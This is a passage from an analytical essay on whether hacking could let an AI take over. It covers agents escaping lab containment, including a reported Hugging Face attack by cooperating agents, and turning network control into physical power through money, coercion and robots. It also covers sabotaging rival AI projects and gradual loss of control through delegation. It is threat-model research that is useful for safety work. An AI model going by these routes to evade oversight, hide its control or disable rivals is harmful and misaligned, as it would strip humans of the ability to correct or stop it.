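The protection also changes once staff begin to use a model for real work, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies more on alignment, safety classifiers and monitoring from that point. Yet for the research stage, OpenAI says that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Alignment is not the only protection left during staff use, since the company monitors all staff use of its frontier models. But Cotra's third step takes place during staff use, when strict isolation can't continue because a model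 without access to the company's code can't do much of the company's work. Her argument now depends less on whether sandboxes contain the model and more on whether the review before staff use can identify an untrustworthy one.

The halt could also become harder to use as a company grows more dependent on AI, because stopping every model would disrupt more of its work. Stan adds that some experts doubt shutdown switches because large models run in data centres around the world, and their developer may not control all of them.

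All of these measures belong to one company, but other companies have the same problem. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (1 September 2026) concluded that the laboratories could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay in their test environments. Ethan Perez, who leads the alignment team at Anthropic, said at about the same time that no laboratory had a robust solution. He thought companies should respond as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to them.

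## Whether control of networks becomes power in the physical world

An AI that secretly controlled its developer would have compute, money and strong successors, but people would still control the land, the power stations and the weapons. Premise 6 is that an AI can turn what it gains on networks into physical power. Hacking can be enough for takeover only if this premise is true.

### Spying, disrupting, destroying and governing

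An intruder who controls computers can produce effects at four levels, and each level asks for more than the last.

| Level | What the intruder achieves | What it takes besides access | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | Copies information | Staying unnoticed | Someone discovers the intruder |
| Disrupting | Stops a system for a while | The right system at the right moment | Staff restore the system, often within hours or days |
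| Destroying | Causes damage that outlasts the intrusion | Equipment that can wreck itself, and knowledge of how it works | Owners rebuild, which can take months or years |
| Governing | Gets people and machines to do as it wants, month after month | Lasting obedience, and force against those who refuse | People revolt, or a stronger rival arrives |

Hacking has worked well in espionage but much less well in battle. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, attribute the difference partly to timing. Spies can take whatever opportunity comes along. The intruders who took personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management in 2015, for example, had to succeed only once, and the date didn't matter. An army, however, needs an effect that it can predict, coordinate with its other operations and repeat.

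Governing is harder still, because someone who blacks out a city can stop its factories but can't make anybody work in them. Maschmeyer (2023), in *A new and better quiet option?*, examines subversion, the secret use of an opponent's own systems against it. He distinguishes three strategies, manipulation, erosion and overthrow, and concludes that cyber operations can carry out only erosion, which weakens an opponent without putting anyone else in charge.

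A takeover does not require governing people. By Karnofsky's definition, an AI could also succeed by killing everyone or containing them by force. An AI that did either would not need people to obey it, but it would need another way to run everything people now run.

### Money that hires people

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. The Korea Times' *What to know about the $6.3 bil. hack on Binance* (2026) describes it as apparently the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Hackers took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit the previous year. The Binance money could pay about 127,000 people for a year at an assumed salary of $50,000.

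The thieves could not spend everything they stole. Cryptocurrency platforms froze $2.7 billion, and the US Justice Department obtained court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of that (Greig 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*). The remaining $3.7 billion or so would still pay about 73,000 people. But the hackers were still laundering it two weeks after the theft, and every conversion into ordinary money costs money and risks another freeze. They had also reached only a wallet connected to the internet, and Binance keeps the vast majority of its customers' assets offline.

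To turn money into physical power, an AI would have to spend it through people who don't know whom they work for or don't mind. Small purchases look feasible, since people already take jobs from employers they have never met. Larger purchases attract questions, such as a local government wanting to know who owns a new chip factory. An advanced one can also cost around $20 billion and takes years to build, so even all the money stolen from Binance would not pay for it.

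North Korea is the best example of hacking that pays for physical power. The FBI and Binance blamed the theft on a North Korean group, and experts have said the country uses such thefts to support its economy and nuclear programme. But North Korea already had territory, scientists and an army to guard the laboratories. An AI would have to buy these things from people who could take its money and then report the AI. Stolen money would therefore do much more to help an AI rent servers and hire a small staff than to help it hold power against a government.

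### Coercion through threatened disruption

In May 2021, criminals hacked Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down for about five days and paid the hackers 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million. The US Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of them. The extortion worked, at least at first, because the demand was small compared with the damage and the company did not need to know who the hackers were.

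An AI attempting a takeover would have to make large demands of its targets. The political scientist Erik Gartzke writes in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that the target of a threat must believe that an attack will probably follow if it refuses, and that the attack will do unacceptable harm. A hacker has trouble proving either without revealing which systems are vulnerable, which lets the target repair them.

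Suppose a hacker threatens a government with $10 billion of damage and demands $5 billion. If the government thinks the attack has an 80% chance of working, refusing would cost $8 billion on average, so paying looks cheaper. But if the threat prompts the government to search for the flaw the hacker plans to use, and this lowers the chance to 30%, refusing would cost $3 billion on average, which is less than the demand. A missile threat doesn't have this weakness, because the target can't make the missile harmless just by learning where it will land.

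Coercion also works badly in secret. Gartzke asks how anyone could surrender "to no one in particular", and points out that an anonymous attacker will struggle to hold a victim to a promise. An AI could collect ransoms while posing as a criminal gang. But to give a government orders for years, it would have to identify itself, or at least some entity for the government to obey, and it would lose much of the secrecy that premise 4 relies on.

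An AI that used hacking to coerce people would also have to survive their response. In Axios' *The Big One*, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, says that states know America might not respond "only in cyberspace". If the AI ran in a known data centre, the response could be as simple as cutting the power. An AI with hardware that nobody could reach would be safer, but such hardware is one of the main things it might have been using coercion to get.

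### Machines and robots under computer control

Some intrusions can control physical machinery. Saxe, the former AI security lead at Meta, told ChinaTalk that Stuxnet may have had the largest strategic effect of any hack so far, and recalled that it disabled a couple of hundred Iranian centrifuges. The attackers made equipment in a guarded plant damage itself. But a centrifuge can only spin, so even complete control of the plant would not have let them defend it or build anything in it. Most computer-controlled machines are similarly specialised.

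Robots that can do many kinds of work would let an AI do physical work without human helpers, provided that the robots existed in large numbers, could handle unfamiliar jobs and took instructions over a network. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that millions of them could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It also expects the benefits of robots to outweigh their risks in most contexts, and thinks that existing security practices could reduce the risks if people applied them properly.

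Hijacked robots would still need supplies. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that a weapon beyond human control eventually runs out of fuel, ammunition or maintenance. They compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident. A large force could do far more harm before it stopped, but it would need charging stations, spare parts and mechanics to keep going. In an exercise about a robot insurgency, RAND gave the AI control of water and power supplies as well as robots and drones. Control of the power supply would help with charging, but people or machines would still have to repair the power lines.

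### Disabling an opponent's equipment

An AI that could not use other people's equipment might switch it off, as in Karnofsky's scenario of worldwide infiltration. Saxe gives the example of a Russian attack on Ukraine's power grid, which cut off a couple of hundred thousand people for about four hours, until the operators switched to manual control and restored the supply. Many physical systems can also be run manually, which works against any intruder who can reach only the computers.

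A disruption of only four hours can be enough to help an attacker whose soldiers are already on their way. Caracas briefly lost power as American forces arrived during Operation Southern Spear in Venezuela. Bahrami and colleagues treat this as a well-timed use of hacking. Special operations teams then carried out most of the operation. Russia also combined cyberattacks with its invasion of Georgia in 2008. Against Ukraine in 2022, an opponent closer to its own strength, Russia's opening cyberattacks were limited in scale and the Ukrainians recovered quickly. An AI without forces of its own could cause the same kind of disruption but would have no soldiers to take advantage of it.

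Keeping equipment disabled is a race between attack and repair. If attacks continue at a steady rate, the average number of sites out of action is

successful attacks per day × days needed to repair each site.

If 100 attacks succeed each day and repairs take four hours, about 17 sites are down at any moment, but that number rises to 6,000 if repairs take 60 days. Bahrami and colleagues similarly compare the velocity of attack with the velocity of recovery. They argue that AI could attack faster than an opponent can restore its systems, so that damage which is reversible in each case becomes permanent in practice.

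More copies of an AI raise the attack rate. Repair time depends much more on the equipment, and on whether an attack breaks it or only stops it. According to Axios, the former US defence secretary Leon Panetta worries that attackers with AI will also disable backup systems, which would slow repairs. On the other hand, the attack rate would probably fall as owners disconnected their machines and switched to manual control. Worldwide infiltration therefore works best as a single surprise attack, and the AI would have to use it to gain a lasting advantage before people recovered.

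### The sceptical case from security studies

Scholars of war doubted the power of hacking long before AI agents could do it. Thomas Rid, one of the two writers on attribution discussed earlier, treated hacking as something short of war in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2011). Calvo (2014), a critic, quotes his reasons. Computer attacks make sabotage and espionage easier, but neither rises to the level of war. Attackers can damage a technical system without physically harming the people who run it, and they can steal data without sending anyone into danger. Rid therefore thought that hacking reduced political violence.

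Gartzke argues that hackers may interrupt a country's electricity or communications, but that this changes the balance of power only if the harm is large and lasting. Causing such harm usually requires physical force, which can exploit the interruption before it ends. He concludes that hacking mostly benefits states that already have strong militaries.

Maschmeyer explains why a hacker rarely gets even the interruption on the desired terms. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), measures an operation in three ways:

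- Speed is the time from the start of the operation until it produces effects.
- Intensity combines the severity of the effects on each target with the number of targets.
- Control is how far the hacker commands the target system and the effects produced through it.

Hackers work secretly through systems that somebody else built, so making an attack faster, more damaging or more precise tends to weaken it in the other two respects. A hacker in a hurry has less time to study the target, so the attack is likely to do less or to go wrong. A hacker who wants to do great damage with precision needs longer to prepare.

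Maschmeyer tested his theory on five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, using interviews in Ukraine, leaked Russian documents and forensic reports. He chose a leading cyber power facing a much weaker opponent because the trade-off seemed least likely to hold back such an attacker. The evidence supported his theory, but it comes from one conflict, and all the attackers were people.

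### Which limits belong to human attackers

A state may choose sabotage over bombing to limit the risk to its agents and its reputation. An AI need not share that preference, so Rid's evidence about states is a poor guide to how violently an AI would act. Gartzke argues that many possible attacks never happen because nobody able to carry them out would benefit, but an AI with unusual goals might benefit from an attack that no government would want. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, told Axios that a major attack would hit a few targets because it makes no sense to use the best weapons on everything, though doing so might make sense in a takeover attempt.

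Hacking is also limited by how slowly it proceeds, which is largely due to people. Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion* explains that hackers need time to study a target and find suitable weaknesses. In AISI's simulated networks, AI agents have cut this work to hours. Even for people, some of the delay comes from habit. According to an article in War on the Rocks, US Cyber Command spends weeks or months on operations that could help within hours because it inherited the patient culture of an intelligence agency, "not because the technology demands it".

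Bahrami and colleagues go further, attributing the whole shortfall in speed, intensity and control to human limits, such as how many campaigns one team can run at once. They expect AI to remove those limits. Two of the five writers work at Dreadnode, where one of them builds AI hacking agents, so those two have a commercial interest in such agents being important. The group is also asking whether hacking could influence a state's decisions, which an AI could do without coming close to a takeover.

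Their case is convincing for speed and the number of targets, but weaker for control. An AI still has to work through systems that people built and can change. Greater speed wouldn't let it override manual switches or make up for a lack of soldiers, and thousands of copies may be harder to direct than one team. Nakasone suggests that a state could accidentally cause a food or water crisis if it lost control of an agent inside the relevant systems, and an AI could make the same mistake with its own copies.

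AI probably weakens Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control, but doesn't remove it. An intruder that works ten times faster can do more damage in a given week, but it would still have more control if it took longer. Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's assessment left out several key factors. In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) argued that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. Takeover is about as important as a goal can be, but it need not be urgent. A patient AI could give up speed to gain intensity and control, though somebody might find it during the extra weeks.

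### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, RAND published a study that looked at the last steps of an AI attack instead of the first. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it by finding one. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to, and a scenario counted only if every human died.

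The study found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even launching all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. Pathogens were a plausible threat that could not be ruled out, but extinction would still be difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and an AI would have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Mass-producing very potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, but the study did not make clear how AI would be instrumental in this.

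In all three cases, the RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of key cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that operate physical equipment, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection.

According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked any one of them would fail. Hacking bears directly on the second and can help an AI hide, which is part of the fourth. It does nothing for the first and little for the third, so on RAND's account hacking alone is not enough to cause extinction. It may not be necessary either, because people could connect an AI to the equipment themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists a government's deliberate use of AI in nuclear decisions as one of the paths the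 team considered. The team expected that an AI involved in those decisions without permission would have gained access through computer connections, when nuclear safeguards were weak.

Extinction is a stricter test than takeover in one way, because a few isolated villages might save the species and still have no say in its future. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked to carry out any later plan. These are good reasons not to read the RAND study as reassurance about takeover. But the objection assumes that the AI has already won control, and the second and third items on RAND's list are largely about whether it could gain control and keep it.

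### The maintenance problem

An AI that used hacking to wreck the economy would soon damage itself, because data centres need electricity and cooling, power stations need fuel and crews, and the crews need food, transport and wages. The RAND team imagined an AI that used drones to spread a virus, and judged that once enough people had died, the infrastructure the AI relied on "would almost certainly shut down".

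Electricity would be the urgent part. A power grid needs constant attention, and without it an AI might lose most of its computers within days. Chips last longer. If a share f of them fails each year and nobody makes more, the share left after n years is

(1 − f)^n.

If 10% of the chips failed each year (an invented rate), 59% would still work after five years and 35% after ten. An AI that needed only 1% of them to go on thinking and planning could last about 44 years. Losing the chip factories would therefore limit the AI's growth long before it threatened the AI's survival. The attempt could end in its first week, however, if the AI lost its power supply.

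Dubber and Lazar argue that software agents, unlike rogue weapons, can spread and strike without fuel, munitions or maintenance. This is true only while somebody else keeps the computers running. A rogue agent can depend on the civilian economy for as long as that economy works, which may be long enough to do terrible harm, but it can't keep running if it destroys that economy.

The AI could build robots to replace human workers before it attacked. Enough robots to run and repair a few solar plants and data centres might be sufficient at first, since a small base can grow. But building them would take time and money, and people would probably notice the construction unless it looked like ordinary business. The AI could instead leave the economy intact and keep people working in it, by force or by hiding who was in charge. It would then have to govern them, which is the task hacking is least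 suited to.

An AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason not to cause mass destruction while it still depended on existing infrastructure. But it would have to plan ahead to recognize this. An agent pursuing some narrow goal might shut down a power grid without considering that its own computers ran on it. That could be a catastrophe, but it would not be a takeover, because no AI would be left in control afterwards.

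In 2026 people still did most of the work in power stations, mines and chip factories, so an AI that captured computer networks would still depend on them. If robots did that work and took their orders over networks, this dependence would largely disappear. An AI that captured the networks would then also control what it needed to survive, and hacking might be enough for a takeover.

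## Disabling rival AI projects to remain the only one

An AI that still needs human workers to run power stations and chip factories could limit its hacking to stopping anyone else from building an AI that could compete with it. This would leave the physical economy intact. Stopping rivals could also make a temporary lead permanent, which is a step in Bostrom's argument that a single power might end up in charge of the world.

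### From a lead to a singleton

In Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*, one project gets ahead of the others, its lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage, and it uses this advantage to form a singleton. Whether the lead grows enough depends mostly on how quickly AI goes from human level to far above it. If this takes days or weeks, Bostrom reasons, the first project will almost certainly finish before another starts, but if it takes decades, several projects can go through it together. Past races suggest leads of a few months to a few years. In six technologies that mattered to both the United States and the Soviet Union, including the atomic bomb and crewed spaceflight, the runner-up was between 1 and 60 months behind.

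Bostrom's main example is a change that takes one year. The AI reaches the crossover after nine months, when it starts to contribute more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined. Progress then speeds up, and the AI reaches strong superintelligence three months later. The first two columns of figures are Bostrom's, and the other two extend his example to a closer race.

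| Milestone | Leader | Rival six months behind | Rival one month behind | The same rival after a five-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Month 9 | Month 15 | Month 10 | Month 15 |
| Strong superintelligence | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 13 | Month 18 |

With a six-month lead, the leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks it could then disable the competing projects and make its control permanent. With a one-month lead, it would have only a month to act before it had an equal. If it could delay the rival by five months, it would have the same six-month lead as in Bostrom's example. Sabotage therefore matters most when the change takes months or a few years, because a leader that finishes in a week doesn't need it and one that needs decades would have to keep it up the whole time.

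A singleton, as described in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, but it may contain many independent agents with their own aims. It therefore need not be the only AI. A dominant AI could leave weaker systems alone if it could stop them from catching up.

Paul Christiano doubts that a lead would grow this much. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he points out that new technologies usually spread, because a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world. By the same arithmetic, a company spending $100 billion would need a 100-fold jump, so the growth of AI budgets has weakened this objection.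 Sabotage weakens the objection further by slowing competitors, though it would have little effect on the parts of the world economy unrelated to AI.

Even a project with a decisive strategic advantage might choose not to use it. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer the world, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike. Bostrom suggests an AI might hold back less. Few people would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might value resources differently. Human conspirators must also worry that a smaller group among them will push the rest out. Bostrom thinks a single unified AI would not have this problem, but a swarm might.

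### Why a rival AI could be more dangerous than people

People threaten a misaligned AI mainly because they can switch it off. If it found hardware they could not reach, this threat would shrink, and the AI's advantage over people in speed and numbers would probably keep growing. A rival AI would be harder to outpace because it could work just as fast, run as many copies and search networks for intruders continuously. It would also compete for the same chips and electricity, and it might gain a decisive strategic advantage first.

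The AI would also have little time to disable its rivals, because developers keep training stronger models. Unless it controlled its own developer, its most dangerous rival might be the model that the developer planned to replace it with.

Early on, people would be a greater danger to a misaligned AI than rival AIs would, since people own all the machines. Two misaligned AIs might also prefer a bargain to a fight that either could lose. Agents based on two different OpenAI models worked together in the attack on Hugging Face, though the same company had trained both. An AI that shared human aims would have the least reason to bargain, because it could help people find the misaligned AI and shut it down.

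### Four conditions for successful sabotage

To remain the only serious project, an AI would have to know of every rival, reach each one, stop it for long enough and avoid a physical response.

Even governments have difficulty knowing of every rival. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek partly credited better algorithms, which a count of its chips would not have revealed. An AI that could read developers' internal files would learn more than it could from satellite images, but it would first have to know whose files to read. Bostrom points out that an ordinary software company could serve as a front for a secret project.

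Access to a rival's network might not be enough to disable much of its equipment. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.) AI hardware is spread over many sites, with different equipment and operators. Abecassis expects defenders to notice an attack and stop it before it reaches most of that hardware, if only by turning off the power.

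Stopping a rival for good is harder than slowing it down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to a version saved before it began. In the war games that Abecassis has seen, which he acknowledges are a limited sample, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never halted either. His evidence counts heavily against permanent sabotage, but a delay of a few months could still be enough for a leading project that was about to finish.

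The last condition conflicts with the others, because an attack that disables many developers at once would be hard to hide. Wildeford and Delaney report in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the United States declared in 2018 it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Quiet interference with training would be safer for the AI but would probably delay each rival less.

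### A worked example

Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of disabling each rival, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n rivals fall is

0.9^n,

which is 59% for five rivals and 12% for twenty. To have a 90% chance of disabling all twenty, the AI would need to succeed against each one about 99.5% of the time.

Treating the attacks as independent may make the estimated chance of disabling every rival too low or too high. Developers use much of the same software, so one flaw might open the way into all of them, but the first attack could also warn the others. Even after a successful attack, a developer with a spare copy of its model weights can resume work once it has machines to run them on. The table uses invented numbers for each case.

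| Assumption | All five rivals fall | All twenty rivals fall |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack has an independent 90% chance | 59% | 12% |
| One shared flaw has a 90% chance of working everywhere | 90% | 90% |
| The first attack has a 90% chance, and a warning cuts each later one to 80% | 37% | 1% |
| Each attack has a 90% chance, and the AI must then destroy a backup with an 80% chance | 19% | 0.1% |

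An AI trying to disable its rivals has more targets if their weights have been stolen or copied, and many more if the models were openly released. It fails if even one copy survives, for example on a disconnected drive. If 1,000 people have downloaded a model, an AI with an independent 99% chance of deleting each copy has about a 0.004% chance of deleting them all.

Someone with a surviving copy of a rival AI's weights and only a few machines can run the model but can't train a much stronger one, so the copy isn't necessarily a competitor. An AI might therefore ignore the weights and attack the large data centres, or the factories that supply them with chips. There are far fewer of these, and damaged equipment takes longer to replace than a deleted file. The AI would have to spare the data centres and factories it needed itself.

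### States that threaten to sabotage each other

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the world could be more stable because AI projects are easy to sabotage. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

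A country that races towards superintelligence endangers every other country if it loses control of its AI, and may become powerful enough to dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have a strong motive to disable the project in either case, and a country that expects this has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that rises from spying to covert interference with training, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, physical strikes and finally wider hostilities.

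They also think developers cannot easily escape the threat. A huge underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that each work about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They think a full-speed recursion would probably lead to loss of control, so a threat that prevented one would also protect against some forms of AI takeover.

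MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, rather than on retaliating after an attack as nuclear deterrence does. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They regard it as a temporary measure, meant to last some years until countries can agree on inspections and other ways to verify one another's work.

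### One weakness, two uses

A state that wants to deter its rivals and an AI that wants to eliminate them could use the same intrusions, but deterrence requires much less of them. Imagine six projects, one of which makes a dash for superintelligence. If each of the other five has an independent 50% chance of stopping it, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5^5 = 0.97, or 97%.

The leader would have to disable all five rivals and survive their attacks. If it has a 90% chance of disabling each one, it has a 59% chance of disabling them all. Its chance of surviving their attacks is 3%, so its chance of doing both is about 2%. Widespread vulnerability therefore favours deterrence as long as everyone can strike in time. A leader that struck before its rivals knew they were in a race would do much better.

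MAIM could also help a misaligned AI. Its proponents want states to expand their stock of cyberattacks against AI projects. An AI that worked for a military hacking unit, or broke into one, might find these attacks ready to use. States that expect sabotage from each other would also readily suspect each other whenever a training run failed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training is unpredictable even without interference, which would make covert sabotage hard to recognise.

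Wildeford and Delaney object that an AI could imitate another country's style of attack, so that nobody could tell whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage gives a project a reason to hold back no matter who the saboteur is. This is a reasonable answer when all the saboteurs are states that want to preserve a balance, but it offers no way to distinguish them from an AI that wants to end that balance.

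### Critics and replies

Many critics doubt that countries could agree on when to act. AI improves in small steps, so a government could move towards recursive self-improvement without any single step being large enough to justify an attack. Arnold adds that a government might mistake a harmless cloud computing project for a race to superintelligence, or miss a real race altogether. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise when a competitor is close to the threshold.

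Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a usable red line and that deterrence can work without an exact one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect recursive AI improvement to take months or years, which would leave time to react. The nuclear example shows that a vague threat can deter, but a destroyed power grid is much easier to see than an automated research programme on a company's own servers. Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to tell when sabotage is justified.

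Abecassis also thinks that threatening only to delay a country's project is too weak when the prize is world dominance. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) makes the related point that a country that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if the race goes on, since a country that has to protect its projects has less to spend on research. They add that a country that fortifies its projects and refuses to negotiate gives its rivals a clear warning. This reply defends a more modest claim than the original, because it accepts that some countries might keep racing.

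Escalation is the most serious danger. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would attack an American data centre if it feared a nuclear response, and they suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination. If so, the threat to attack isn't credible. If China did attack, it might start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence creates these risks and that clear rules about escalation would reduce them. The risks probably do exist without MAIM, but a government that has planned for sabotage and regards it as legitimate may be more willing to use it.

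Other researchers would rather make projects harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to strengthen its AI industry against disruption and prepare to counter hostile uses of AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Resilience would also protect against a misaligned AI, since any developer that recovered quickly would still be a rival to it. Under MAIM, states would keep large projects vulnerable to each other, and an AI might exploit the same openings. MAIM's proponents want to protect model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, but a developer can't easily keep a system open to one skilled intruder without exposing it to others.

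### How many rivals there were in late 2026

Several organisations were close to the frontier in 2026. METR's assessment early that year covered four American companies. In August 2025, Arnold had counted at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, as well as Mistral in France and the leading Chinese firms, which increasingly released their models openly. An article in Lawfare predicts that AI capabilities will spread even faster than advanced weapons did, partly because digital technology is fairly easy to copy.

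An AI that tried to eliminate all its rivals would therefore start closer to the twenty-rival case than to the five-rival case, and it could not list all the places that held downloaded copies. Bostrom also expects governments to take over projects on their territory that seem close to a breakthrough, and a wave of sabotage would give them another reason to do so. They could then rebuild the projects under military guard. Under these conditions, it looks very unlikely that hacking alone would eliminate every rival.

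Delaying only the few projects that could overtake the leader is more plausible, and there may be fewer of them in future. If Patel is right that OpenAI and Anthropic will own most of the world's compute from 2028, an AI that controlled one of them would have a single large rival to hold back. It would still have to finish before the smaller projects caught up. AISI found a lead of 4 to 7 months over open models on cyber tasks. If the lead stayed near the upper end of that range, it would be enough in Bostrom's example where the change takes one year, but not if the change took ten years.

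## Routes to takeover that need no cyberattack

Several writers expect AI to gain control without hacking, through persuasion, new technology, or people putting it in charge of companies, ministries and armies. An AI with that much authority would already control most of the systems it might otherwise hack. If any of these routes works, takeover does not require hacking.

Some routes seem to need no hacking only because the step that would require it gets little attention. The definition of an intrusion as unauthorised entry helps identify such steps. An AI that runs a company's payroll and diverts money using its own password is stealing but not hacking, because its managers gave it the password. But an AI that needs files its managers have kept from it must break in or get someone to let it in.

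### Losing control through delegation

In the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano doubts the usual picture of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. He expects people to hand over control themselves, because AI will be best at goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can show how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should. The loss of control then goes roughly as follows:

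1. Companies, police forces and governments give AI goals they can measure, such as profit or a low number of reported crimes.
2. The AI improves the measurements in ways nobody wanted. A police system might make people feel safer by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.
3. People correct the goals for a while, until the systems become too complex to understand and they need AI for the corrections too.
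4. Large-scale reforms fail, because millions of AI systems pursuing simple goals work against them.

Christiano doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people because they have always needed them. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will carry out orders.

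AI could remove institutions' needs for people one at a time. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't. People who lost their wages would also lose most of their influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to please its citizens, as in some states funded by oil. Automated police could stop protests before they grew. Repairing one institution might also weaken another. For example, if the government supported everyone who had lost their job, it would prevent poverty but gain power over them.

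Hacking plays no part in this argument. Kulveit and colleagues think the process requires no coordinated power-seeking or deliberate scheme, and each AI system might do exactly what its owner asked. The result might therefore not be an AI takeover. Humanity would have lost the ability to decide its own future, but perhaps to markets and automated offices that no AI controlled. It would become a takeover only if AI systems kept power that people wanted back.

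*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, noting that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because a decline over decades would give people many chances to change course, through elections and strikes or after accidents. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to prevent this. Countries that restricted AI would become poorer, so the most powerful economies might be the ones where people had lost the most influence. This is a better explanation of why one country might not restrict AI on its own than of why all countries would fail to agree to restrict it.

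People might also become unable to stop delegating work to AIs. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce could prevent them from going back. His argument depends on how many AIs there are and how much they do, so it would hold even if none of them could hack.

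### Trusted systems that act together

The second half of Christiano's essay describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well because people give more responsibility to systems with good results. Training could therefore produce such systems without anyone intending it. Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen, but he finds it very plausible that it would happen by default.

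At first, these systems make money for their owners, give sensible advice and look harmless. A few fail visibly, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears, and people deal with each case. But society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, the systems have more to gain from seizing control than from behaving well. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of failures, and the survivors face AI systems they can't get rid of. In a quieter version, military leaders find that their automated forces ignore an order, and any response they attempt runs into the same problem.

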